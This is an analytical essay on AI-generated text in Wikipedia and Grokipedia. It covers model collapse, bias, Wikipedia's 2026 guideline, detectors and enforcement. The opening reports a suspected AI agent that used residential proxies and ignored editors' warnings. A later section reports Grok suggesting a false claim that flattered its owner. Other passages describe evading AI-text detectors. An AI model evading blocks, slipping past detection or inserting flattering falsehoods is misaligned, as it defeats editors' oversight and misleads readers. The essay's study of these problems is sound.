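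On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, which disguise where a connection comes from, and had ignored warnings. Editors blocked that account too, but a block does not stop an unknown operator from opening another account.

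## The value of a human-written encyclopaedia when anyone can generate text

Most objections to generated text concern its errors, and models make fewer of them each year. The statements in WikiCrow's gene articles are already better supported than those in Wikipedia's. If software could soon write about any subject as accurately as Wikipedia's editors do, with footnotes that support the text equally well, editors who still wanted to refuse its articles would need reasons other than errors. They might argue that readers can already generate the text themselves, that future models should learn from human writing, that newcomers become editors by writing articles, or that somebody should be accountable for what an encyclopaedia publishes.

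### Readers can already ask a chatbot

Someone curious about a beetle can ask a chatbot for an overview at any level of detail, then ask follow-up questions. If the chatbot is as accurate as an encyclopaedia, a saved copy of its answer seems to add nothing, and it starts to go out of date immediately.

A stored encyclopaedia article has the same wording for everyone. A teacher can send a class to it, a writer can cite a particular version, and a reader who corrects a mistake corrects it for all later readers. A chatbot may answer two people differently, and if one of them points out an error, the other usually doesn't benefit.

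One editor's check of a stored article can also serve all its readers. If an editor spends four hours checking 40 claims and 10,000 people read the result, that is about 1.4 seconds of work per reader. Even with only 50 readers it is about five minutes each, far less than if they all checked a chatbot's answer themselves. But storing a draft that nobody has checked saves each reader only the few seconds it takes to generate one. As with translations, then, redundancy is a good reason to refuse raw output, but not to refuse a generated article that an editor has checked.

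Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes, began with subjects that already had plenty written about them. *What did Elon change?* found that when Grokipedia launched in October 2025, it had about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but they covered subjects that drew 69% of Wikipedia's page views. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) estimated that, other things being equal, a Wikipedia page had an 83% chance of having a Grokipedia counterpart if it was in the most-viewed group, and a 0.5% chance if it was in the least-viewed group. Grokipedia has since grown to more than 6 million articles, so it now covers many obscure subjects too.

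Chatbots rely on stored articles. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite an analysis from March 2026 that counted roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with 356,000 of Grokipedia. A reader who follows one of these citations to a human-written page gets something close to a second opinion. If a similar model wrote the page, agreement between the page and the answer is weaker evidence that either is right.

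### Training later models on generated articles

LLM developers train their models on Wikipedia, and some editors want to keep it useful for that purpose. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the English edition's ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Most of the corpus is still human writing, but it also includes the town articles that Rambot generated and any chatbot text that nobody has noticed. Brooks and colleagues estimated that about 5% of some 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated.

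The best-known evidence for this worry is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

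The main cause is that a finite sample tends to miss rare things. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain beetle, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the beetle is:

> (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If none of the generated texts used for training mentions a rare beetle, the next model cannot learn about it or reproduce it. If the process repeats, the chance that the beetle has dropped out of the text rises to about 73% after five generations. Common facts survive, so the text becomes more uniform even before it becomes absurd. Real models also learn frequencies imperfectly, and each generation adds new mistakes to the earlier ones.

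Later work showed that this outcome depends on throwing the human text away. In the original experiment, the damage was already much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the human text in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding each new batch to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the data and adds an error proportional to 1/*i*². The total, relative to the error of the first model, therefore stays below

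> 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. This is closer to what happens on the web, where new text mostly joins the old. But a bounded error can still be large. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows.

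Developers can limit the damage from model collapse by training on Wikipedia articles as they stood before ChatGPT's launch. The site's version history preserves this text, though it doesn't cover later events. Developers can also leave out generated passages if editors have labelled them. In large languages, then, model collapse is a better argument for labelling generated text than for refusing it. The case for refusing it is stronger in small languages, where models can learn errors from generated articles and repeat them in new ones.

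A more lasting concern is that models may overlook errors like their own. Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong whether a person or a model writes the article, and that an AI checker misses 20% of human errors but 50% of errors made by a related model. After the check, 0.4% of claims in the human-written article are still wrong, compared with 1% in the generated article. These miss rates are invented, and the real difference may be smaller. The November 2026 test in which AI systems checked their own claims about scientific papers can't show whether such a difference exists, because it included no human errors for comparison.

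Training models on generated articles can also make errors harder to detect. If a generated article contains a false date and the next model is trained on it, a reader who asks that model about the date may get the same false answer. A journalist may then publish the date, which gives Wikipedia's editors a source to cite. Human errors have spread through newspapers in this way for years, but with generated text, one of the tools people would use to find the mistake is the model that made it.

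### Whether people still become editors

Many editors began by correcting a mistake or writing an article about their home town. According to the recruitment argument, if software does this work, fewer people will learn to do it, and Wikipedia will eventually run out of people who can judge what the software writes. This objection would apply even if the software's articles were perfect.

Wikipedia is already losing readers, and with them potential editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, a decline it attributed to generative AI and social media. Wikipedia also pays to serve automated requests from AI systems. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" of that cost.

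Earlier studies found smaller or more limited effects. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or editors, though readership grew less in languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that, among newly created, popular articles, those similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more views and edits than those that were not.

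All these findings concern chatbots outside Wikipedia. The English edition lost readers while its editors were removing generated text, so the decline can't show what publishing that text would do. More relevant evidence comes from two cases in which outsiders added content in bulk to a volunteer project.

Volunteers draw OpenStreetMap much as others write Wikipedia. Its organisers started the American map with Census Bureau data, but through an oversight some counties received less complete data than others. *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (Nagaraj, 2021) found that the counties with more complete data later attracted less volunteer activity and ended up with worse maps. The most committed volunteers were not discouraged. Nagaraj suggests that people feel less ownership of a map they did not start.

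In *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2022), Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues added text to randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and followed them for four years. The additions led to more edits in the first two years, mostly to the added text, but had no large effect on how much the articles grew in the long run.

The two results are compatible, because a longer article on a city still leaves plenty for a newcomer to do, while a complete street map leaves very little. So a few checked drafts would do little harm to recruitment, but a finished article on every subject might do a lot. Millions of bot articles did not bring many editors to the Cebuano edition, which gives no reason to expect mass-produced articles to attract them.

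News may be especially important for recruiting editors. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that users of both Wikipedia and Grokipedia had edited in late 2025. On Wikipedia, the pages that attracted the largest shares of editors were mostly about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died, and Sanae Takaichi, who had just taken office. If an AI agent updated these pages within minutes, newcomers would lose one of the most obvious reasons to make a first edit.

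Some people, however, are willing to correct machine-written text. In a large sample of Grokipedia's articles, DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had suggested nearly 40,000 edits between them, including more than 8,000 from one person. But over half of the contributors had suggested only one edit. Correcting sentences also teaches people less than writing an article, which requires them to find sources and decide what matters.

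An edition could test the argument by listing 1,000 missing subjects, publishing checked, generated drafts on a random half, leaving the rest for volunteers, and counting the new editors who arrived through each group over two years.

### What Grokipedia copied and what it changed

Grokipedia is the largest attempt so far at an encyclopaedia without human editors, so it is the best available comparison for arguments about trust. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal. Readers can suggest changes through a form, and an LLM accepts or rejects them.

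Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia. According to *What did Elon change?*, 56% of the articles at launch carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals. The others averaged 77%, and some were copies without the notice. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found two distinct groups, with 34% highly similar and 66% clearly different. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent disputes.

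Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia in total, but fewer per thousand words because its articles are much longer. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed, and *What did Elon change?* used it to compare the two sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
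| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia would be expected to do better on its own list, but independent ratings gave a similar result. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of its citations, while Wikipedia did not cite it.

Studies differ on whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on scholarship. Of the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most at launch, 19 were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100. But *Epistemic Substitution* found that Grokipedia had a smaller share of scholarly citations than Wikipedia, first in heavily edited articles and then in a sample of 200 core topics from September 2026. Both findings can be right, because the website count covers only the most-cited sources across each whole site. For important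 subjects, *Epistemic Substitution* is the better guide.

*LLMpedia* checked Grokipedia's claims about 1,000 heavily edited subjects against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims and contradicted 1.8%, and the rest could not be settled. That is a fairly good result, but Grok could copy or consult a well-maintained article on these subjects.

Grokipedia's articles on less famous subjects can be much less accurate. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about him. Only seven of them seemed to be invented. Another article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's article about him had no errors and was about an eighth as long.

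### Accuracy does not settle neutrality

Two accurate articles can leave different impressions of the same person. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, give the example of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports that he signed it, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate".

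Koch and Posztos scored each sentence by using a program to estimate the probability that its author supports conservatives, then subtracting the probability that the author supports liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans' biographies scored further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Only 53% of Democrats' biographies did so, and their average score was nearly the same on both sites. The difference seems to reflect the politicians' own views more than their party. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, scores rose about twice as steeply from the most liberal to the most conservative on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily showed no extra shift.

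The program cannot distinguish a writer who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length, so longer descriptions may explain part of the difference. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing on both sites, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia, so Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either.

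*LLMpedia* showed how easily an instruction can produce such a slant. The researchers told models to write about Dutch colonisation in South-East Asia as a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral author. The left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones. But the share of checkable claims that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two of these authors.

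This is a strong reason for caution even about accurate generated text. Wikipedia's editors have biases too, but they argue with one another, and it would take a great many of them to change the slant of a million articles. If a single model wrote those articles, one hidden instruction might be enough. The risk would be lower if volunteers used several models and edited the drafts, though models trained on similar text may share a slant.

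### Who answers for the text

In August 2026 DiResta and Robertson reported that Grokipedia appeared to have stopped changing on 24 April, though xAI had not announced a halt. They examined 34,519 articles with suggested edits and found no suggestions that the system had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. 13,002 suggestions were still "in review". Before 24 April, half of all suggestions had received a decision within about three minutes. About 480 archived pages from before and after that date showed no change in the text.

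The log of past edits was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted edits as rejected. For example, Grokipedia had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, but the log later listed nine of them as rejected, even though the article seemed to include their content.

Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September, but it was still badly out of date. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing* that, in a check of ten countries whose leaders had changed since April, eight of its articles named the wrong head of government. It still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July and Wikipedia's editors had recorded the change the same day.

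Such failures can harm people who have a biography on the site. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's original article on her falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. The danger is different in Musk's own entry. Columbia Journalism Review reported that on 31 January, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding that Musk had never been mentioned in them, although the batch mentioned him several times.

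These cases are good evidence against an encyclopaedia that one company controls, but weaker evidence against generated text on Wikipedia. If an editor published a checked draft there, the version history would still record who added it, and anyone could challenge it on the talk page. Review would not depend on a company's continued interest. Wikipedia is accountable mostly because of these arrangements, which would remain in place if software drafted the text.

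If an encyclopaedia publishes generated text, its editors might lose the ability to find out why an article leaves something out. When a person has written an article that omits a famous criticism, other editors can ask the author why. An author who has read the literature may have a reason, such as that later historians rejected the criticism. An editor who only checked the footnotes of a generated draft can confirm that each statement is supported, but may not know why the model left something out.

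### The case for openness

Slate reported in 2023 that Richard Knipel, who published the ChatGPT draft of "Artwork title", and Andrew Lih both worried that Wikipedia was losing its early boldness and developing a "knee-jerk resistance to change". Wikipedia began by letting strangers publish first and correct later, which many experts thought absurd. Editors who reject a draft because of its origin, without considering its content, give up some of that openness.

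If an article is accurate, well sourced and balanced, readers who need it are better off having it, however it was written. A chatbot would give them much the same text without the version history or the checked footnotes, so editors can't easily argue that readers should ask one instead.

Human articles also have faults that generated text could help to repair. Adair's Wikipedia biography contained no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He called Grokipedia's prose terrible but found that AI was good at finding details on obscure websites, and he wants Wikipedia's editors to use it for that. Wikipedia described the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in one very long sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table. An editor could adopt these improvements without publishing Grok's sentences, so the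 two examples are better evidence for using AI in research and layout than for publishing generated articles.

The recruitment argument, that accepting generated articles might leave the encyclopaedia with fewer editors, is the hardest for advocates of openness to answer because the interests of today's readers conflict with those of later ones. Refusing a good article on malaria certainly harms readers now, while the loss of editors from accepting it is hypothetical. When a subject is important and no volunteer is likely to write about it soon, the needs of today's readers should come first. It makes more sense to leave a village history unwritten, because a local newcomer might enjoy writing it.

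Knipel and Lih's warning also applies to rules that remain after the reasons for them have gone. Editors who exclude generated text because it fails verification should reconsider once it passes. But if they exclude it to protect recruitment, the exclusion becomes more important as models improve, because more people will be tempted to let software do the writing.

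## The rules communities have adopted and whether they can be enforced

Editors of the English Wikipedia took more than three years after ChatGPT's launch to agree on a general ban on generated text. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models gives one reason for the ban, that such text often violates the core content policies. Some supporters had another reason. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," the influential editor Barkeep49 told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. More accurate models would weaken the guideline's reason but not Barkeep49's.

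### From failed proposals to a prohibition

Wikipedia editors began debating chatbot text in December 2022. In October 2023 they considered making a page of advice on large language models a rule, but there was "overwhelming consensus to not promote" it, according to Wikipedia's project page on artificial intelligence. The page remained an essay, Wikipedia's term for advice that editors don't have to follow.

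In January 2024, Wikipedia editors discussed a much shorter proposal for a large language model (LLM) policy. It would have required editors to check all LLM output by hand, including the references, and to disclose which model they had used. Other editors could have removed, without further discussion, any text that broke the rule. The proposal was moderate, close to the view that a generated draft is acceptable after a claim-by-claim check, but it failed, and editors reached no consensus on any wording.

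Bjork-James explains why these debates stalled. Some editors wanted to enforce the existing content rules regardless of who or what wrote a text, while others wanted to limit or ban LLM text added in bulk. Supporters of AI tended to argue as if any ban would forbid grammar checks. Opponents struggled to find even a minimal list of banned uses that enough people would accept.

Narrower rules did better. In December 2024 editors agreed that administrators could discount or strike out obviously generated comments in discussions, and in 2025 they decided against most images made wholly by AI. In a discussion that opened in July 2025, they agreed overwhelmingly on a new ground for speedy deletion, known as G15. An administrator can delete a page under G15 if it has at least one of three signs that any reasonable human review would have removed:

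- text meant for the person who asked for the article, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- implausible references to sources that don't exist
- nonsensical citations

These signs are evidence both that an LLM wrote the page and that nobody reviewed it. Editors kept the list short. In August 2025 they refused to add Markdown, a formatting code common in chatbot output, because it is not a consistent sign of an LLM. A proposal to add emojis also failed.

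The speedy deletion criterion G15 is unlikely to remove many good articles, but it misses most of the bad ones. Most of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's review failed verification, but few had invented references. Editors have to repair the articles it misses or take them through a week-long deletion discussion. Lebleu, of WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

Wikipedia editors adopted their first guideline on LLM-written articles on 24 November 2025. Its two sentences, reproduced in Willison (2025), described LLMs as useful tools that "are not good at creating entirely new Wikipedia articles" and told editors not to use them to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not cover LLM-written paragraphs in existing articles, and an editor who had given the model an outline could argue that the resulting article was not from scratch.

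Lebleu told 404 Media that a follow-up proposal for a fuller guideline failed, although the discussion closed with consensus for something in the same spirit. Lebleu then proposed a new text, written with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, and editors accepted it on 20 March 2026.

### What the March 2026 guideline forbids

Editors may no longer use LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles, with two exceptions. They may ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use an LLM to translate an article from another language edition, under a separate guideline that requires competence in both languages. The prohibition does not affect existing bots or editors who use a chatbot only to look for sources.

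The rule is a guideline, which editors "should generally follow" while allowing for exceptions, although news reports often call it a policy. In principle, editors could therefore agree to an exception for a tested system such as WikiCrow.

404 Media gives the vote as 40 to 2, and other reports give it as 44 to 2. The first figure appears more widely, but this is weak evidence for it, since outlets such as Quartz took it from earlier coverage. Adair mentions only a discussion "involving more than 40 editors", which fits both. The difference matters little, because support was about 95% or 96% either way. The low turnout is a bigger limitation. The English edition has about 250,000 active accounts, and the few dozen people who took part probably included many who spend their time removing generated text.

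According to The Slop News, an AI-written site that cites the discussion itself, one opponent, GreenLipstickLesbian, argued that the guideline gives people a reason to lie about using AI. If an editor has an LLM draft a section, checks every claim in it and then discloses this, others may remove the section for breaking the guideline, whereas it will probably stay if the editor says nothing. The guideline therefore discourages disclosures that would help reviewers decide what to check.

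A supporter, NicheSports, wrote that "almost no one reviews LLM-generated content sufficiently" for compliance with the content policies, although most people believe they do. If that is right, reviewers could not have relied on editors' checks, so when those editors stop disclosing their LLM use, reviewers lose little except the knowledge that software wrote the text. Nobody seems to have measured how often editors who use LLMs check the results properly, so this disagreement remains open.

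David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough.

### Rules elsewhere

Editors of other language editions have made different choices.

| Edition | Measure | Exceptions or scope |
|---|---|---|
| English | Prohibition of LLM-written article text, March 2026 | Copyediting one's own text; translation |
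| Ukrainian | Prohibition of LLM-written article text, May 2026 | Proofreading one's own text; translation |
| Spanish | Prohibition of LLM-written article text | No exceptions |
| German | Policy similar to the English one, adopted shortly before it | Applies to the German edition only |
| French | A planned tool to find AI-generated news sites among references | Concerns sources, not article text |
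| Chinese | A clean-up project, partly still in preparation | Organises volunteers; not a content rule |

The Ukrainian rule is close to the English one. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), translators must know both languages and check the result carefully, editors may still use LLMs for tasks such as finding reliable sources, and whoever adds a text is responsible for it. Lebleu, the source for the German edition, told 404 Media that it had "paved the way". 林 describes the Chinese project, and LaLIST describes the French plan.

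The Spanish approach is simpler. Under the English guideline, an editor accused of using an LLM can reply that it only corrected the grammar, and others then have to work out whether it also added content. Many participants in Wiki Education's programmes said they had "just" used the writing assistant Grammarly. Wiki Education found that Grammarly's smallest fixes never set off its detector, while text from the more advanced features did. A ban on copyediting with AI therefore covers edits that nobody can detect, and people who would never paste in a chatbot's article may ignore it. It also takes away a useful tool from editors writing in their second language.

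Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched. The answers were often wrong but looked good, and people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. In 2023 many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company told them that in most cases they could no longer remove answers on suspicion of AI use. The company believed moderators were suspending innocent people, while the moderators thought the new instructions made the ban almost impossible to enforce.

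### How editors recognise generated text

Volunteers first relied on stock phrases to identify generated text. In 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT often wrote that something "stands as a testament" or had a "rich cultural heritage", and often ended articles with a conclusion. By 2025, according to Le Fil IA, the signs were more structural, such as too many groups of three and too many sentences of the form "not only a bridge but a symbol". A single sign doesn't prove that text was generated, but an article full of them is suspicious.

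Editors publish these signs in a guide, which is advice and not policy. As 林 points out, people who write that way themselves will also match the description. Anyone who wants to avoid detection can paste the list into a chatbot and tell it to avoid the signs.

Detectors look for statistical patterns that people cannot easily see. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025), in *WETBench*, tested eight of them on 101,940 human and generated texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Earlier tests had mostly asked a model to write a whole article from its title. Quaremba and colleagues instead chose three tasks for which editors had said they might use an LLM:

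1. Writing the first paragraph of a new section. The model received questions that the paragraph should answer, along with material from a web search.
2. Writing an article's introduction from the rest of the article.
3. Rewriting a biased passage in neutral language.

The human texts dated from before ChatGPT's launch, so they almost certainly contained no chatbot prose. Detectors trained on examples of human and generated text classified 78% of texts correctly on average. "Zero-shot" detectors, which have no such training and rely on measures such as how probable the words are according to another language model, averaged 58%. If half of the texts were generated, guessing would score 50%.

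The results are poor partly because text from these tasks resembles human writing more closely than an article generated from a title alone does. The tasks are also closer to what a moderately careful editor would do. The models and detectors are now out of date, and the averages combine widely varying results across languages, models and tasks, so 78% is not a good estimate for any particular detector today. But the study gives strong reason not to assume that a detector that recognises whole pasted articles will also recognise a single rewritten paragraph.

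Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, has done much better at recognising human writing. Researchers ran it on students' edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's launch, without giving it the dates, and it classified all of them as human. This is good evidence that it seldom flags ordinary prose written by people. It makes mistakes with bibliographies and outlines, which mix sentences with fragments and formatting. Wiki Education turned off its alerts for those exercises and now extracts the prose from an edit before testing it.

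Some software looks for traces of a chatbot instead of judging the style. Edit filters check every edit against a set of conditions and can log it or warn the editor. The English edition has had a filter for possible AI-generated text since 5 December 2025 and one for possible AI-supplied citations since 16 September 2026. ChatGPT has often added a tag to links that shows they came from it. Such a tag is strong evidence that somebody found the source through ChatGPT, but the guideline allows that. Reviewers can therefore use this kind of filter to find edits to check, but a match doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

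The English edition's warning about text pasted from a chatbot, which also relies on hidden information, became standard on all other editions on 8 October 2026. A determined contributor can probably avoid it by pasting the text into a plain-text editor first. The warning should work better with newcomers who don't know the rule, because they see it before they publish and before another editor has to accuse them.

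### How much new text is generated

Brooks and colleagues based their estimate of about 5% for August 2024 on two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars. They set the threshold so that the detectors wrongly flagged only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, then applied it to new articles. The flagged share was lower in German, French and Italian than in English.

The share of flagged pages is not the same as the share of generated ones. If a detector flags a share *F* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the generated ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, the share that is really generated is

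> p = (F − f) / (s − f)

If a detector flags 5% of pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of generated pages is about 4.5% if it catches 90% of them, and about 8% if it catches only half. Brooks and colleagues presented their results as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the detectors miss many generated pages.

Later estimates put the generated share of new text at about 20% in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Generated text had probably become much more common since 2024, but a different detector, threshold or selection of pages could explain part of the rise, as well as the small fall between the last two estimates. That fall is poor evidence that the prohibition worked, since editors did not adopt it until 20 March.

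These estimates are also a poor measure of how much an LLM contributed to each page. Some of the flagged articles from 2024 promoted businesses or political interests. Others were on harmless subjects, and their writers may have used AI only for assistance. A page that someone wrote and then heavily polished with an LLM may count the same as an advertisement that nobody read before publishing.

### False accusations

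The chance that a flag is wrong depends on how common generated text is, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For every 10,000 pages, the results would be:

| Generated pages | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |

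A detector's flag is good evidence that a new article by an unknown account was generated, if a fifth of such articles are, but much weaker evidence against an edit by someone from a group that rarely uses chatbots. If a ban succeeds and generated text becomes rare, a larger share of the remaining accusations will be false, even though the detector has not got worse.

With a weaker detector, most flags can be wrong even when generated text is common. If 20% of pages are generated and a detector classifies both human and generated pages correctly 78% of the time, like the average trained detector in *WETBench*, about 53% of the pages it flags will be human-written.

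Prolific editors face an additional risk. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who makes 200 substantial additions would, if the errors were independent, have an 87% chance of at least one false flag:

> 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A detector that wrongly flags an editor's writing as generated because of its style is likely to do so again. False flags are therefore concentrated on a few editors, which makes repeated flags on one person's work weaker evidence than they seem.

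Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, nobody should impose sanctions based on "stylistic or linguistic signs" alone, because some people write like LLMs. Editors should consider whether the text complies with the content policies and look at the person's recent edits. According to 林, a very high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion either.

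Even a correct flag can lead to a false accusation if the generated text was already in the article, as in a handful of Wiki Education's cases. Checking the article's version history would usually show who added the text.

These protections also limit what the prohibition can achieve. Suppose a reviewer suspects that an LLM wrote a section, but every claim matches its source, there are no traces of a chatbot, and the author denies using one. The only evidence left is the style, so the section will probably stay and the author will go unpunished. In practice, editors can enforce the rule mainly against people who admit to using an LLM, leave obvious traces, or add text that fails verification. Someone who checks a generated draft thoroughly and doesn't disclose it is fairly safe. The failed proposal of January 2024 would have had much the same result for that person, except that it would have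 required disclosure.

Editors also need to be able to open sources to enforce rules that depend on them. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that The New York Times, The Guardian and others have begun to limit the Internet Archive's access to their pages because they are concerned that AI companies collect articles from it. The Archive preserves old copies of web pages, and Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles there. If a newspaper removes a story that the Archive was not allowed to copy, editors may be unable to tell whether a citation to it is sound.

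### Whether guidance works

The best evidence that people will follow a rule against generated text comes from Wiki Education. It has told its participants since mid-2025, before the English Wikipedia adopted its own rule, never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. That autumn it added a training module and began checking participants' edits in near real time with the detector Pangram. Anyone whose text it flagged received an automatic email. If the text was in a live article, the participant, an instructor, a member of staff or another Wikipedia editor removed it.

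Pangram produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, but only 314 (22%) concerned live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises in sandboxes, so many participants heard about the problem before they had published anything. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors in the autumn, and 217 of them had more than one alert. About 5% of participants had an alert for a live article. The organisation had expected about 25% to add generated text to articles, based on the earlier trend.

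That 25% is a projection, and there was no control group that went without the emails. Some participants may also have learned to hide their use of AI, for example with "humanisers", programs that reword generated text to get it past detectors. But concealment could explain the whole difference only if four out of five people who would have added generated text did so undetected. This seems unlikely among students who were new to Wikipedia and had mostly received no more than one alert. The programme probably reduced the amount of generated text, though perhaps by less than the difference between the two figures.

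The emails may have worked partly because Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check whether the sources support the text, not as proof of guilt. In an end-of-term survey, 87% of the instructors whose classes had received alerts found them somewhat or very useful. Pangram provided its service free, and Wiki Education now recommends a larger version of its system for all of Wikipedia, so neither is a neutral judge of the results. Still, Wiki Education published its own failures in detail, and they were more embarrassing than anything critics had found.

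These conditions would be hard to reproduce across Wikipedia. Students had instructors who graded them and paid staff who answered their questions. An anonymous newcomer has neither, and a company advertising itself has no wish to follow the advice. The result is most relevant to people who use a chatbot because they don't know that its footnotes are unreliable. There are probably many of them, and warning them takes little effort.

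### Ban, disclosure, review or a separate space

An edition that does not want to publish unchecked generated text has four main options, and it can combine them.

A ban is the easiest rule to explain. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, praised the March guideline to Adair for being simple and clear. A ban also saves reviewers' time, because once someone admits to pasting in a chatbot's article, editors can remove it without first showing which of its claims are wrong. The main drawbacks are that it excludes good drafts and gives people a reason to hide their use of chatbots. Both drawbacks grow as models improve, since more of the text that people hide or discard would have been acceptable.

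A disclosure rule would give honest contributors less reason to hide their use of LLMs, and reviewers could give their drafts extra attention. Editors suggested disclosure as early as February 2023. The following month they discussed a tag for LLM edits, but concluded that it was impractical with the technology of the time. A disclosure rule is no easier to enforce than a ban, because a reviewer still has to prove that an unlabelled text is generated. Errors in labelled text also remain unless somebody checks for them.

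Mandatory review deals with the errors directly, but anyone can say they checked everything, and other editors cannot see whether it is true. Wiki Education's requirement of a quotation for each claim largely solves this problem. Editors could enforce such a rule without a detector if it applied to every long addition by a new account, however the person wrote it. Careful newcomers who write their own text would then have more work, and some might give up. If only flagged text needed quotations, fewer people would have the extra work, but the rule would again depend on a detector.

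The last option is a separate space for generated drafts, outside the encyclopaedia and hidden from search engines. Contributors would label their drafts and could move them into the encyclopaedia only after supplying the quotations and getting an editor's approval. The English edition already allows something similar for raw translations. A general version would give honest users of LLMs somewhere to put their work, and it would answer part of GreenLipstickLesbian's objection, because admitting to AI use would no longer mean losing the text.

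Such a space could easily fill up with drafts that nobody wants to review. An edition could limit each person to one or two open drafts and automatically delete any whose author has not supplied the quotations within a month. Reviewers would then review only drafts whose authors had already opened the sources. People who wanted to publish quickly would still have a reason to avoid the space and paste their text straight into an article, so editors would need to keep the prohibition everywhere else.
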